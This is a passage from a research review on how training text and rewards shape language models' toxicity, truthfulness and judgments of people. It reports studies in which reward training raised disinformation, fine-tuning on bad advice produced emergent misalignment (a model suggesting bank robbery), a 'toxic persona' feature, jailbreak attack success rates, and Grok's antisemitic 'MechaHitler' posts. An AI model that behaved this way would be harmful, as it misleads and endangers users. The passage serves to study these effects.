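| Pythia 6.9B | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.057 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

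After training on ordinary chat, toxicity fell in five of the six models and barely changed in the sixth. After training on Reddit threads, it rose in three and fell in three. A reward learned from votes therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more hostile. This is consistent with Törnberg's finding that likes favour friendly posts, and with Reddit's karma system, which lets readers downvote insults.

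Scott and Roberts conclude that factual accuracy fell in both versions, and they suspect that Reddit users reward popular misconceptions. Their figures support the conclusion about accuracy for ordinary chat, where all six models became less truthful. With Reddit threads, the Falcon and Llama models became less truthful, but the three Pythia models improved. All six models scored lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test, after training on either version, but by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

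The improvement in the Pythia models is somewhat suspect. The two smaller models finished with almost identical truthfulness scores (−5.435 and −5.436) and exactly the same score on a test of stereotypes, although one has about fourteen times as many parameters as the other. Both may have started giving the same kind of empty or broken answer, which would be neither toxic nor false. A sample of their replies would show whether this happened.

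The experiment also lacks a control for the reward. Scott and Roberts compared the trained models with the originals, so training on polite conversation could have lowered toxicity whatever the reward was. They could test this by shuffling the votes among comments, training a reward model on the shuffled votes, and repeating the rest of the experiment.

Scott and Roberts made one change to the reward, which was to give the reward model the name of the community and the time of the comment as well. It then predicted votes better but worked less well for training. Falcon 1B's toxicity rose to 0.100, compared with 0.041 under the simpler reward. They think the extra information let the reward model predict votes from where and when a comment appeared, so it learned less about what makes a reply suitable.

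### Competing for an audience

Votes on old Reddit comments are a fixed record, but a company can keep training a model on whatever its customers choose. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with two open 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who compared two versions of each text and each picked a favourite.

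In the simpler of two training methods, a model learned to imitate the version most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. GPT-4o then checked the texts for false or harmful content. The table gives the percentage of texts with each problem before training and after text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
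|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Problems became more common in nine of the ten comparisons. El and Zou's headline figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. If Qwen wrote one post for each of the 1,024 test articles, that would be an increase from 17 false posts to 49. Its success rate against the untrained model also rose, from 50% to 57.5%. Llama's disinformation fell in the same task, even though its posts also became more popular with the audience.

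Some of the other changes are tiny. The number of pitches in which Llama misrepresented products rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27, a relative increase of 14%. El and Zou averaged over three runs of the checking program, but repeating the check shows only how consistent the checker is. To find out whether the increase was due to chance, they would have to repeat the training. The problems also vary in seriousness. After a bombing that killed at least 78 people, a post that gave the number as 80 counted as disinformation.

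These results are mainly about honesty and give little evidence about whether a model becomes rude. The populist rhetoric comes closest to the hostility described in earlier sections. In one example, the original model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions described the candidate as resisting an assault on it by "the radical progressive left". This resembles the posts about political opponents that Rathje and colleagues found were widely shared.

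The simulated audience limits what these results can show about real people. GPT-4o-mini's votes reflect its estimate of what voters and followers like, which it presumably learned in part from the web. If it overestimates people's taste for conflict, a model trained to win its votes will learn to write more combative text. El and Zou did test Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). They did not test the campaign statements or social media posts on real people.

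Like Scott and Roberts, El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones. A control group trained on versions picked at random would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's preferences. The two experiments are still suggestive, because models usually became less truthful when they learned to win approval. Törnberg found a similar pattern when a program rewrote political posts to attract attention. The rewrites gained far more predicted engagement if they didn't have to stick to the original facts, and they became more moralising and less civil. Telling a model to be accurate doesn't fully solve the problem, since El and Zou told their models to stay truthful throughout.

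### A better test

An experiment on popularity should vary popularity and as little else as possible. Researchers could train models on four sets of posts: short and popular, short and ignored, long and popular, and long and ignored. They would match the sets for topic, date and, ideally, author, because a celebrity's dull post can easily get 500 likes. Comparing popular and ignored posts by the same author would remove most of the effect of fame. Researchers could also separate posts with many likes from posts with many angry replies to find out which kind of attention matters.

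This would take much more data than Xing and colleagues used. In their collection, 1.3% of tweets were long and 2.8% were popular. If the two traits are unrelated, about 370 tweets in a million are both. Researchers would need to start with tens of millions of tweets to fill a set of 1.22 million tokens with long, popular ones.

They should also repeat each training run with several seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the training examples. Suppose that a model's psychopathy score varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure). With n runs in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

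15 × √(2 / n)

With one run each, the standard error of the difference is about 21 points, so a 36-point difference like Llama's would be only 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence. With five runs each, the standard error falls to 9.5 points, and the same difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) is a useful template for this part of the design. It damaged a small Qwen model in several ways, such as training it too aggressively or on the same eight examples over and over, and ran every condition with three seeds. It also included a negative control, a narrow but harmless set of examples that should cause no damage. If a test for "brain rot" also gives a positive result for the negative control, the test is detecting something other than junk.

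The models in such an experiment should be pretrained from scratch, as researchers have already done to study the effect of text about AI. The "Brain Rot" models had finished post-training before they were trained on the tweets, so we can't tell whether they picked up new habits from the tweets or lost some of the good behavior they had learned earlier. Researchers could instead pretrain two models on corpora that are identical except that one contains popular posts and the other contains ignored ones, in realistic amounts. They would then give both models the same post-training. Users of a finished assistant might notice any difference that remained.

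Researchers should replace multiple-choice tests with long, open conversations in which models handle situations such as a tenant's complaint or a colleague's mistake. People who don't know how each model was trained could judge whether it is contemptuous or manipulative, since a classifier would miss polite hostility. The models should also predict what other people would do in these situations, because none of the experiments so far measured that.

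The test should also vary the other speaker's tone. *@GrokSet* (2026) examined an AI assistant's replies in public social media threads and found that toxic replies were rare and usually came after users had asked for a rude persona or been hostile themselves. A test with only polite partners could therefore miss most of a model's bad behaviour. If every partner were hostile, the test couldn't distinguish a model that starts fights from one that matches the tone of the conversation.

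## Testing the effect of openly hostile text on a model

The tweets in the "Brain Rot" study were mostly mild. Other researchers have trained models on much harsher text, including posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for unrestricted discussion.

### Early experiments, 2020 to 2022

The models in the early experiments are now obsolete, but later researchers still use some of the tests.

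Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from an open copy of GPT-2's training set and cut each in half. Five models then continued each first half 25 times. A continuation counted as toxic if Google's Perspective classifier scored it at 0.5 or more. Even when the first half scored below 0.5, GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 50% of prompts and GPT-2 for 48%. GPT-1 did so for 60%, although it was trained on books.

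These percentages count a prompt if at least one of its 25 continuations was toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 2.7% chance of toxicity per continuation would produce the 50%, because 1 − 0.973²⁵ is about 0.5. Real prompts vary in risk, so the true average must be somewhat higher. Gehman and colleagues also chose equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so more than a third of the harmless prompts were the openings of toxic sentences. By the same standard, 2.1% of documents in the open copy and 4.3% in GPT-2's actual training set were toxic.

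To test the influence of training text directly, Gehman and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 further on toxic documents and another on non-toxic ones. Without a prompt, the original model had a 33% chance of writing at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts. The chance rose to 93% after training on toxic documents and fell to 9% after training on non-toxic ones. With harmless prompts, the chance was 48% for the original model, 77% for the copy trained on toxic documents and 23% for the other. GPT-2 adopted the tone of the text it was trained on, but training on non-toxic text did not erase what it had learned before.

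A model can also be hostile by agreeing with hostile comments. For *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers label 2,000 Reddit threads, half of them selected for an offensive last comment. People agreed in 42% of their replies to offensive comments and 13% of their replies to other comments. The researchers suspect that users who dislike an offensive comment often don't answer it. GPT-3 and DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit threads, were also nearly twice as likely to agree with offensive comments as with others. If the researchers are right about the cause, the models learned a pattern that reflects which users choose to reply.

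DialoGPT's developers had removed threads containing offensive phrases from its training data. Probably as a result, only 6 of its 179 offensive replies contained profanity, compared with about 154 of GPT-3's 389. DialoGPT's other 173 offensive replies insulted somebody, or endorsed an insult, without profanity.

In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open model on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Mellor (2022) reports in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that bots running this model, GPT-4chan, then wrote roughly a tenth of all posts on the board over two 24-hour periods, and that many users mistook the bots for people. AI researchers condemned the experiment.

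Kilcher also said that training on 4chan had made the model more truthful, because it slightly outscored GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. The Gradient (2022) points out that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test, so a model would also score higher if it forgot some popular misconceptions and answered more randomly. The GPT-4chan experiment had no control group and mainly shows that a model trained at length on one board will sound like that board.

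### Adding 4chan to a pretraining corpus

Developers are more likely to include hostile text as a small part of a corpus. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the team that built the DCLM corpus) tested this by pretraining models with about a billion parameters from scratch. Every model received the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4, with posts from /pol/ making up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total mixture. The researchers trained each version twice with different seeds.

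They suspected that hostile text might make a model easier to correct, because of how models store concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and measure it for concept i as

the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

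where each v is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

Suppose "hostile" and "about football" have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the model's activations one unit away from hostility would then push them 0.8 units away from football, and the model might become more polite but worse at discussing matches. With an overlap of 0.1, the side effect would be small.

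If a model has N concepts and M dimensions, the highest entanglement can't be lower than

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

Li and colleagues first trained tiny models to represent 12 patterns in only 4 dimensions, for which this limit is 0.43. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of them, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8. A corpus with very little toxic text could similarly leave a model's concept of toxicity entangled with unrelated concepts.

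Results from the larger models gave some support to this idea. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise toxic statements from the activations of individual attention heads, which are small components within each layer. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in models trained with 25% 4chan text than in those trained with none, and more heads had very accurate probes. Models trained with more 4chan text were also better at judging, when asked, whether a statement was toxic. This evidence is indirect because a probe's accuracy doesn't measure entanglement itself.

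### When a more toxic base model becomes a less toxic assistant

Li and colleagues then measured the toxicity of what the models wrote. They used 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a set of benign and toxic statements about 13 groups, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. They compared the untreated models with models that had received one of several treatments:

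- an instruction in the prompt to be respectful
- fine-tuning, meaning further training, on example answers
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two answers
- steering, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes.

The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
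|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the models trained on 4chan text were more toxic than those trained without it, by 8 points on ToxiGen and 15 on RealToxicityPrompts. With every treatment in the table, the models trained on 4chan text were less toxic. After DPO, which companies also use to train assistants, they scored 11 and 17 points lower. A developer who tested only the base models would have chosen the wrong one for building a polite assistant.

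Steered models were least toxic with 10% 4chan text. With more, their toxicity rose but stayed below that of the models with none. After DPO, the ToxiGen score also rose, from 26.9 with 15% 4chan text to 29.3 with 20%.

Some of the gains were small or came with drawbacks. Fine-tuning on example answers left a difference of only about 2 points on either test, which could be due to chance with so few training runs. Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. In the model with 10% 4chan text, it raised the average prediction penalty from 2.62 to 3.23, so the model typically gave the right token only about 54% as much probability as before (e^−0.61 = 0.54).

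A fairer comparison is between models with similar penalties. On ToxiGen, 4chan text still helped a great deal. Weak steering with it gave a toxicity of 16.3 and a penalty of 2.65, while strong steering without it gave 19.8 and 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage nearly disappeared. Medium steering with 4chan text gave a toxicity of 14.3 and a penalty of 2.85, while strong steering without it gave 13.3 and 2.88. Steering may have worked better on ToxiGen because Li and colleagues used ToxiGen statements to study which heads recognise toxicity. The DPO result is more convincing because the penalties were almost equal (2.73 with 4chan text and 2.71 without).

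The researchers also attacked the models with a program that searches for wording that gets a model to comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 77 of 200 requests for the model trained with 4chan text and 92 of 200 for the model trained without it. The difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

### How far the 4chan result carries

The experiment lacks a control in which models are trained on extra posts from a polite forum. The models trained on 4chan text received more text in total, and the extra text was all conversation. Extra polite posts might also have made the models easier to correct, so we can't be sure how much of the benefit came from the hostility.

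It is also uncertain whether the result holds for large models. They have more dimensions, which should leave more room between concepts, but they also learn more concepts. A very large corpus probably contains plenty of hostile text already. The mixture with 10% 4chan text had roughly 2 billion tokens from the board, and Dolma 3 Mix, with 5.9 trillion tokens, would contain as much hostile text if about 0.04% of it were hostile. Adding more may do nothing for a large model if models need a certain number of hostile examples to form a clear concept, but it might still help if they need a certain proportion.

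There is even less reason to expect the same result for subtler bad faith. Posts on /pol/ are full of slurs and insults, so a model can learn their hostility as a recognisable style. David's lukewarm reference for his rival Linda has no such style, so to recognise its bad faith, a model has to infer what David wants and what he is leaving out. Li and colleagues measured toxicity, and toxicity scores tend to miss polite hostility, so a model that learned to replace insults with sabotage would score as an improvement. They also didn't have their models predict how people behave, so the experiment doesn't show whether 4chan text made the models more cynical about people.

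### The "toxic persona"

Bad advice can harm people even when it contains no rude words, and training on it can change a model's character. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice in one field. The models began to give malicious answers to questions outside that field, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

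Training on subtly wrong advice with plausible technical detail caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. The obviously wrong advice also made models give absurd answers, which the researchers counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. The models could therefore become hostile even when the training examples didn't look hostile.

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations down into features, each of which tends to be active on a particular kind of text. They searched 2.1 million features for those that had become more active after the harmful training. They named the feature with the strongest effect on misalignment the "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o produce malicious responses, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.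 Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4o had learned about toxic characters in pretraining and that training on bad advice strengthened one of them.

In web text, the feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious people. Examples include captured Germans' jokes about their wartime attacks and quotes in a news article about an award for sexist remarks. In chat logs, it responded to users who asked a chatbot to play an unscrupulous character. Several other features that could cause misalignment responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and scathing reviews.

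Some of these texts criticise the people they quote, so a model may associate the texts with villainy even though their writers oppose it. But a feature that responds to an article didn't necessarily come from training on that article or similar ones. To establish where the toxic persona came from, researchers would have to remove such text from a corpus and pretrain the model again.

The share of bad examples needed to misalign a model depended on the subject. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, mild misalignment appeared at 25% for bad health advice but not until 75% for insecure code. The toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad examples, before the models' answers showed any problem. Retraining the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its malicious answers.

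### Human text and model-written text

GPT-4o had written the bad advice in these experiments. Mistakes by real people, such as insecure code and wrong answers to maths questions, barely activated the toxic persona, and the misalignment they caused was below 1% unless the models had also become incoherent. This human text wasn't openly hostile, though, and Wang and colleagues don't rule out a stronger effect from clearly malicious writing.

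Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, then searched a million web documents sampled from a Dolma 3 corpus for text that strongly activated the features. Their search turned up fan pages about villains, first-person accounts of abuse, political opinion posts and sarcastic writing on many subjects.

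The researchers paired some of these documents with matching questions, removed web clutter, and fine-tuned three of the models on the result. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, from a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, the largest model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent. When the questions and answers were inspired by random documents instead, it gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time. So dark subject matter contributed to the effect but wasn't enough by itself to produce it.

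Vetter and colleagues suggest that a villain's speech on a web page doesn't change the assistant's character, whereas a villainous answer to a user's question leads the model to associate the villain with the assistant. They couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written wording was responsible for the difference. The format can't always be necessary, because the third-person stories in *Story Imprinting* also changed an assistant's character.

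These results don't necessarily contradict the early experiment in which toxic documents made GPT-2 far more toxic. GPT-2 was a base model, so it had no assistant character to corrupt, and Gehman and colleagues measured the tone of its text rather than the advice it gave. A model can become better at imitating angry web pages without becoming more likely to recommend bank robbery to its users.

### When the instructions are to blame

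On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI trains Grok on public X posts, so observers could easily have concluded that Grok learned its hostility from them.

xAI gave a different explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said that an update the night before had added old instructions to the text that Grok received with users' posts. One told Grok to understand a post's tone and "Reflect that in your response". Another told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI said that these lines led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. It had identified the lines by experimenting with the instructions. In a statement quoted in *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic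 Posts*, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

The timing supports xAI's account. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* points out that training data wouldn't explain why Grok became so antisemitic after a single update. If the same model behaves differently under different instructions, the instructions cause the difference. Training still matters, because a model can match the tone of a hateful thread only if it has learned how such threads sound. But nearly any model trained on the web has learned that, and most chatbots don't write that way.

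Other evidence suggests that the instructions weren't the only cause. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that Grok repeated an antisemitic trope about Hollywood on 5 July, two days before the update. Engadget notes that some of the later posts were unprompted, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the historian Angus Johnston disputed that users had simply manipulated Grok. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, also blamed the training text. In a post reproduced by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours adjusting the instructions but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

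Live web search can cause similar confusion. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025) in *15th July 2025*, Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. It could therefore repeat the name even if the meme had never appeared in its training text.

Researchers could separate these causes by turning off web search and testing one model on friendly and hostile threads, with and without the instruction to match their tone. If the model were hostile only in hostile threads and only with the instruction, the instruction would explain the behaviour. Hostile replies in friendly threads without the instruction would suggest that training was the cause, but researchers still wouldn't know whether it was pretraining or post-training.

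## Checking whether a model expects bad faith from people

To measure what models expect of people, researchers have had them explain a person's motives, estimate how fairly strangers share money, and predict choices that people had already made. A model's politeness reveals little about these expectations. The "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o also reveals little, because a model can know what villains are like without expecting many people to be villains.

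A model's own choices in a game are separate evidence from its predictions about other players, because a model that always cooperates could still predict that its partner will cheat. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), models played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. People in earlier studies cooperated between 20% and 50% of the time. Every model either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated.

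### Why a whistleblower acts

Wu and Shi chose a case in which people can reasonably disagree about motives. Dr Bauer, a hospital doctor, learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, has billed an insurer for treatment that patients never received. He either keeps quiet or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, and four Claude models rated 12 statements about Bauer's motives on a six-point scale. The statements covered duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm or humiliate people. Wu and Shi compared the ratings with those of 867 people from earlier research.

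When Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma rated his concern for others about one point higher than people did and his self-interest about one point lower. It rated his wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower, depending on what he did. All four Claude models, including Fable 5.1, differed from people in the same directions, though some of the gaps were very small. When Bauer kept quiet, however, Gemma rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including duty and concern for others.

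Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had already found this pattern in five other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, those models rated the wish to harm 1.07 points lower than people did and concern for others 1.13 points higher. But they largely agreed with people about which decisions reflected well on Bauer's character, so a test of moral verdicts alone would have missed the difference. In one sample of 125 people, those who read that Bauer had reported the fraud rated his concern for others no higher, and his wish to harm 0.66 points higher, than those who read that he had kept quiet. Every model, by contrast, rated him as more concerned for others when he reported the fraud.

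Ratings cover only the motives that the researchers thought to list. In a related study, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee whose colleagues had given customers misleading advice. They then explained his conduct in their own words. Wu and Shi had Gemma complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story. The table shows how often the answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues.

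| What Stephan did | People | Gemma | Gemma, after a sentence giving Stephan a grudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told nobody | 8.5% | 0% | 69% |
| Reported it internally | 11.8% | 0% | 61% |
| Told the regulator | 9.3% | 0% | 55% |
| Told a newspaper | 16.3% | 1% | 93% |

In total, 23 of the 201 people mentioned such a motive, compared with 1 of Gemma's 400 answers. A sentence about Stephan moving an armchair, as long as the one about the grudge, left the figure between 0% and 7%. Gemma can evidently attribute spite to someone when the story contains a reason for it, but it almost never comes up with a reason on its own.

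The free answers probably exaggerate the difference, because post-training tends to make a model's answers more uniform. If a model nearly always gives the most typical explanation, a motive that one person in nine mentions will disappear from its answers even if the model's estimate of that motive is accurate. When Stephan told nobody, all 100 of Gemma's answers mentioned self-interest, compared with 81% of people's. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in translation, where base models translated ambiguous sentences in varied ways but most of their post-trained versions strongly favoured one reading. Uniformity can't explain the lower ratings so easily, since a rating of 2 instead of 1 can express a small suspicion.

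### Whether post-training hides suspicion

Post-training might have taught Gemma not to voice suspicions that it still represents internally. To check, Wu and Shi wrote short texts about 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the motive they stated. They used these texts to train a probe for each motive, which reads the model's activations just before it gives a rating. They then put the probe's reading and the rating itself on the same scale:

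(value for Bauer − average for texts stating the opposite motive) / (average for texts stating the motive − average for texts stating the opposite)

A score of 1 means that the model treats the story like a text that states the motive outright, and 0 means that it treats the story like a text that states the opposite. The opposite of duty was a wish to harm, and the opposite of concern for others was self-interest. These are the scores when Bauer went to the authorities:

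| Motive | Internal reading | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and the wish to harm, the differences between the two columns are within the margin of error. Gemma represented little malice in Bauer, and the probe detected no suspicion that was missing from Gemma's ratings. Those ratings overstated Bauer's virtue, and even put his sense of duty above that of characters the text explicitly described as dutiful.

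The probe would probably have detected malice if it had been there. When Wu and Shi added that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt, the probe's reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. But a probe measures only one direction in the model's activations, so Gemma could represent suspicion in some other form.

Wu and Shi also tested the base version of Gemma. Its ratings were uninformative because texts stating opposite motives received ratings only about half a point apart, compared with about two and a half points in the assistant. Its internal reading for the wish to harm, taken with a probe, was no higher than the assistant's. If web text had made the base model suspicious and post-training had then removed that suspicion, the reading should have been higher. This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that web text makes models suspicious, but it is weak because it comes from one story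 and one model, and the probe passed its checks in only two of the layers that Wu and Shi examined.

Bauer is also fictional, so we can't say whether the people who suspected him or the models that didn't were right. People may be too cynical about whistleblowers, possibly because they have read the same web text. The models' favorable judgments may also be specific to whistleblowers, whom films and newspapers often portray as heroes, and might not extend to a landlord who keeps a deposit. The models in *Beyond Right and Wrong* overestimated people's anger and disgust, so models don't always err towards mildness.

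A low rating for malice can also reflect caution. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) found that GPT models did badly at recognising a faux pas (a remark that unintentionally hurts someone) because they were reluctant to commit to a conclusion, though they could make the inference. Gemma's weak internal reading makes caution a less likely explanation for Gemma, but outside researchers can't run the same check on Claude.

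### How much a stranger gives back

The trust game has a real answer to compare with, because thousands of people have played it for money. Two players start with $10 each. Player A sends some of it to player B, the experimenter triples the amount, and B decides how much to return. If A sends x dollars and B returns a fraction r of what arrives, A's gain or loss is

3rx − x = x(3r − 1)

Suppose A sends $5, so that B receives $15. In past experiments, B returned 37.2% on average, or $5.58 in this case. A finishes with $10.58 and B with $19.42. A gains 58 cents, but would have lost 50 cents if B had returned 30%. A profits only if B returns more than a third, so a fairly small error in what A expects can make a profitable choice look foolish.

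Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, estimated how much 20 models expect B to return. They showed each model the results of five simulated pairs, in which A had sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, and asked what fraction the next B would return. They used the answer to simulate five new pairs, showed the model those, and asked again, repeating this 30 times. Five pairs are limited evidence, so each answer should be a compromise between them and what the model already expected. Over many rounds, the influence of the starting figures fades and the model's prior expectation remains.

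We can work out how fast this happens for an ideal statistical reasoner. The five transfers add up to $25, or $75 once tripled. If the reasoner's prior expectation counts for as much as n dollars of evidence, its new estimate is

(n × expected return + 75 × observed return) / (n + 75)

If the expectation is as spread out as people's real returns, n is about 17, and each round closes about 18% (17/92) of the gap between the current estimate and the expected return. A chain that started at 90% would on average be within one percentage point of 37.2% after 20 rounds. Real models' answers also typically settled within 20 rounds, although the models aren't ideal reasoners.

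GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the human results. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected B to return less than people do. Grok's training on X posts doesn't readily explain this, since GPT-5.2 shifted in the same direction and its developer doesn't own X. Both models might also overestimate how calculating people are. A player B who cares only about money returns nothing, so a model could predict low returns because it expects people to maximize their own earnings.

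A model can match the human average and still be badly wrong about how players behave. Some models, including Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, produced estimates with two peaks, one for stingy players and one for generous ones. In an extreme hypothetical case, a model that expected half of all players to return nothing and the other half to return 74% would match the human average almost perfectly.

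The prompt may also have made some models look better informed about people than they are. It instructed the model to imagine being a behavioural economics researcher, and the trust game has a large published literature, so a close match with human results could come from memorised studies. The game also measures only selfishness, since B can't hurt A except by keeping the money.

Expectations also depended on how Yan and colleagues described player A. GPT-4.1 expected B to return about 18% to a cold, incompetent A and 45% to a warm, competent A. Warmth alone added 16 percentage points, and competence alone added less than 2.

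*A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) compared models with people on decisions such as how much to lend somebody or how long to let them babysit. Both trusted competent and honest people more, but models usually also gave more trust to those who showed signs of benevolence, which mattered much less to the human participants. This suggests that kind words may influence models too much. A dishonest person with a warm manner might therefore get more trust from a model than from a human lender, which is the opposite of expecting bad faith.

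### Predicting people's next move

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well language models predict 10,050 decisions people made in repeated games. Some players divided money by making and rejecting offers, haggled over a price, or decided whether to buy from a seller who might lie about quality. Others played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a game about coordinating with a partner who has different preferences. For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history so far. They recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer, such as "accept" or "reject", and calculated how well these probabilities correlated with people's choices.

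They did this for 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version. The table shows how often each version predicted better. It leaves out pairs where neither model reached a correlation of 0.3 or where either put too much probability on irrelevant words.

| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money | 75 | 4 |
| Buying from a seller who may lie | 32 | 4 |
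| Haggling over a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and coordination game | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the repeated games, the base models won 213 comparisons to 22, or 380 to 100 without the exclusions. They also won about five to one when both versions received identical prompts, so prompt format wasn't the reason.

The post-trained models usually predicted better in one-shot games and lotteries. In the repeated games, they also won 61 to 32 on the first decision about dividing money, when the players had no history together, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

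Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what people do from what they approve of. Post-training rewards answers that raters like, so it may push a model's predictions towards fair and sensible conduct. This makes the predictions more accurate when people do behave sensibly, as they often do in a simple one-off decision. But after several rounds, players bluff, hold grudges and punish each other, which few raters would recommend.

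The base models matched people's decisions better than their post-trained versions did, but not especially well. In the game about dividing money, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation (0.45² = 0.20). The post-trained version had a correlation of −0.03.

The human players also faced AI opponents. In most games, the opponent had a name such as Alice, and players didn't know it was a language model. In the prisoner's dilemma and coordination game, they knew they might be playing against a program. People may play differently if they suspect this. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues found in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), an experiment with 3,552 people, that players became less fair, trusting and cooperative when language models were involved. *Humans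 expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that some players expected a model to be more cooperative than a person. Even players who suspected nothing were reacting to a program's offers and messages, which may have provoked them less than a human rival's would, so the results don't show how well base models predict quarrels between people.

### People as better calculators than they are

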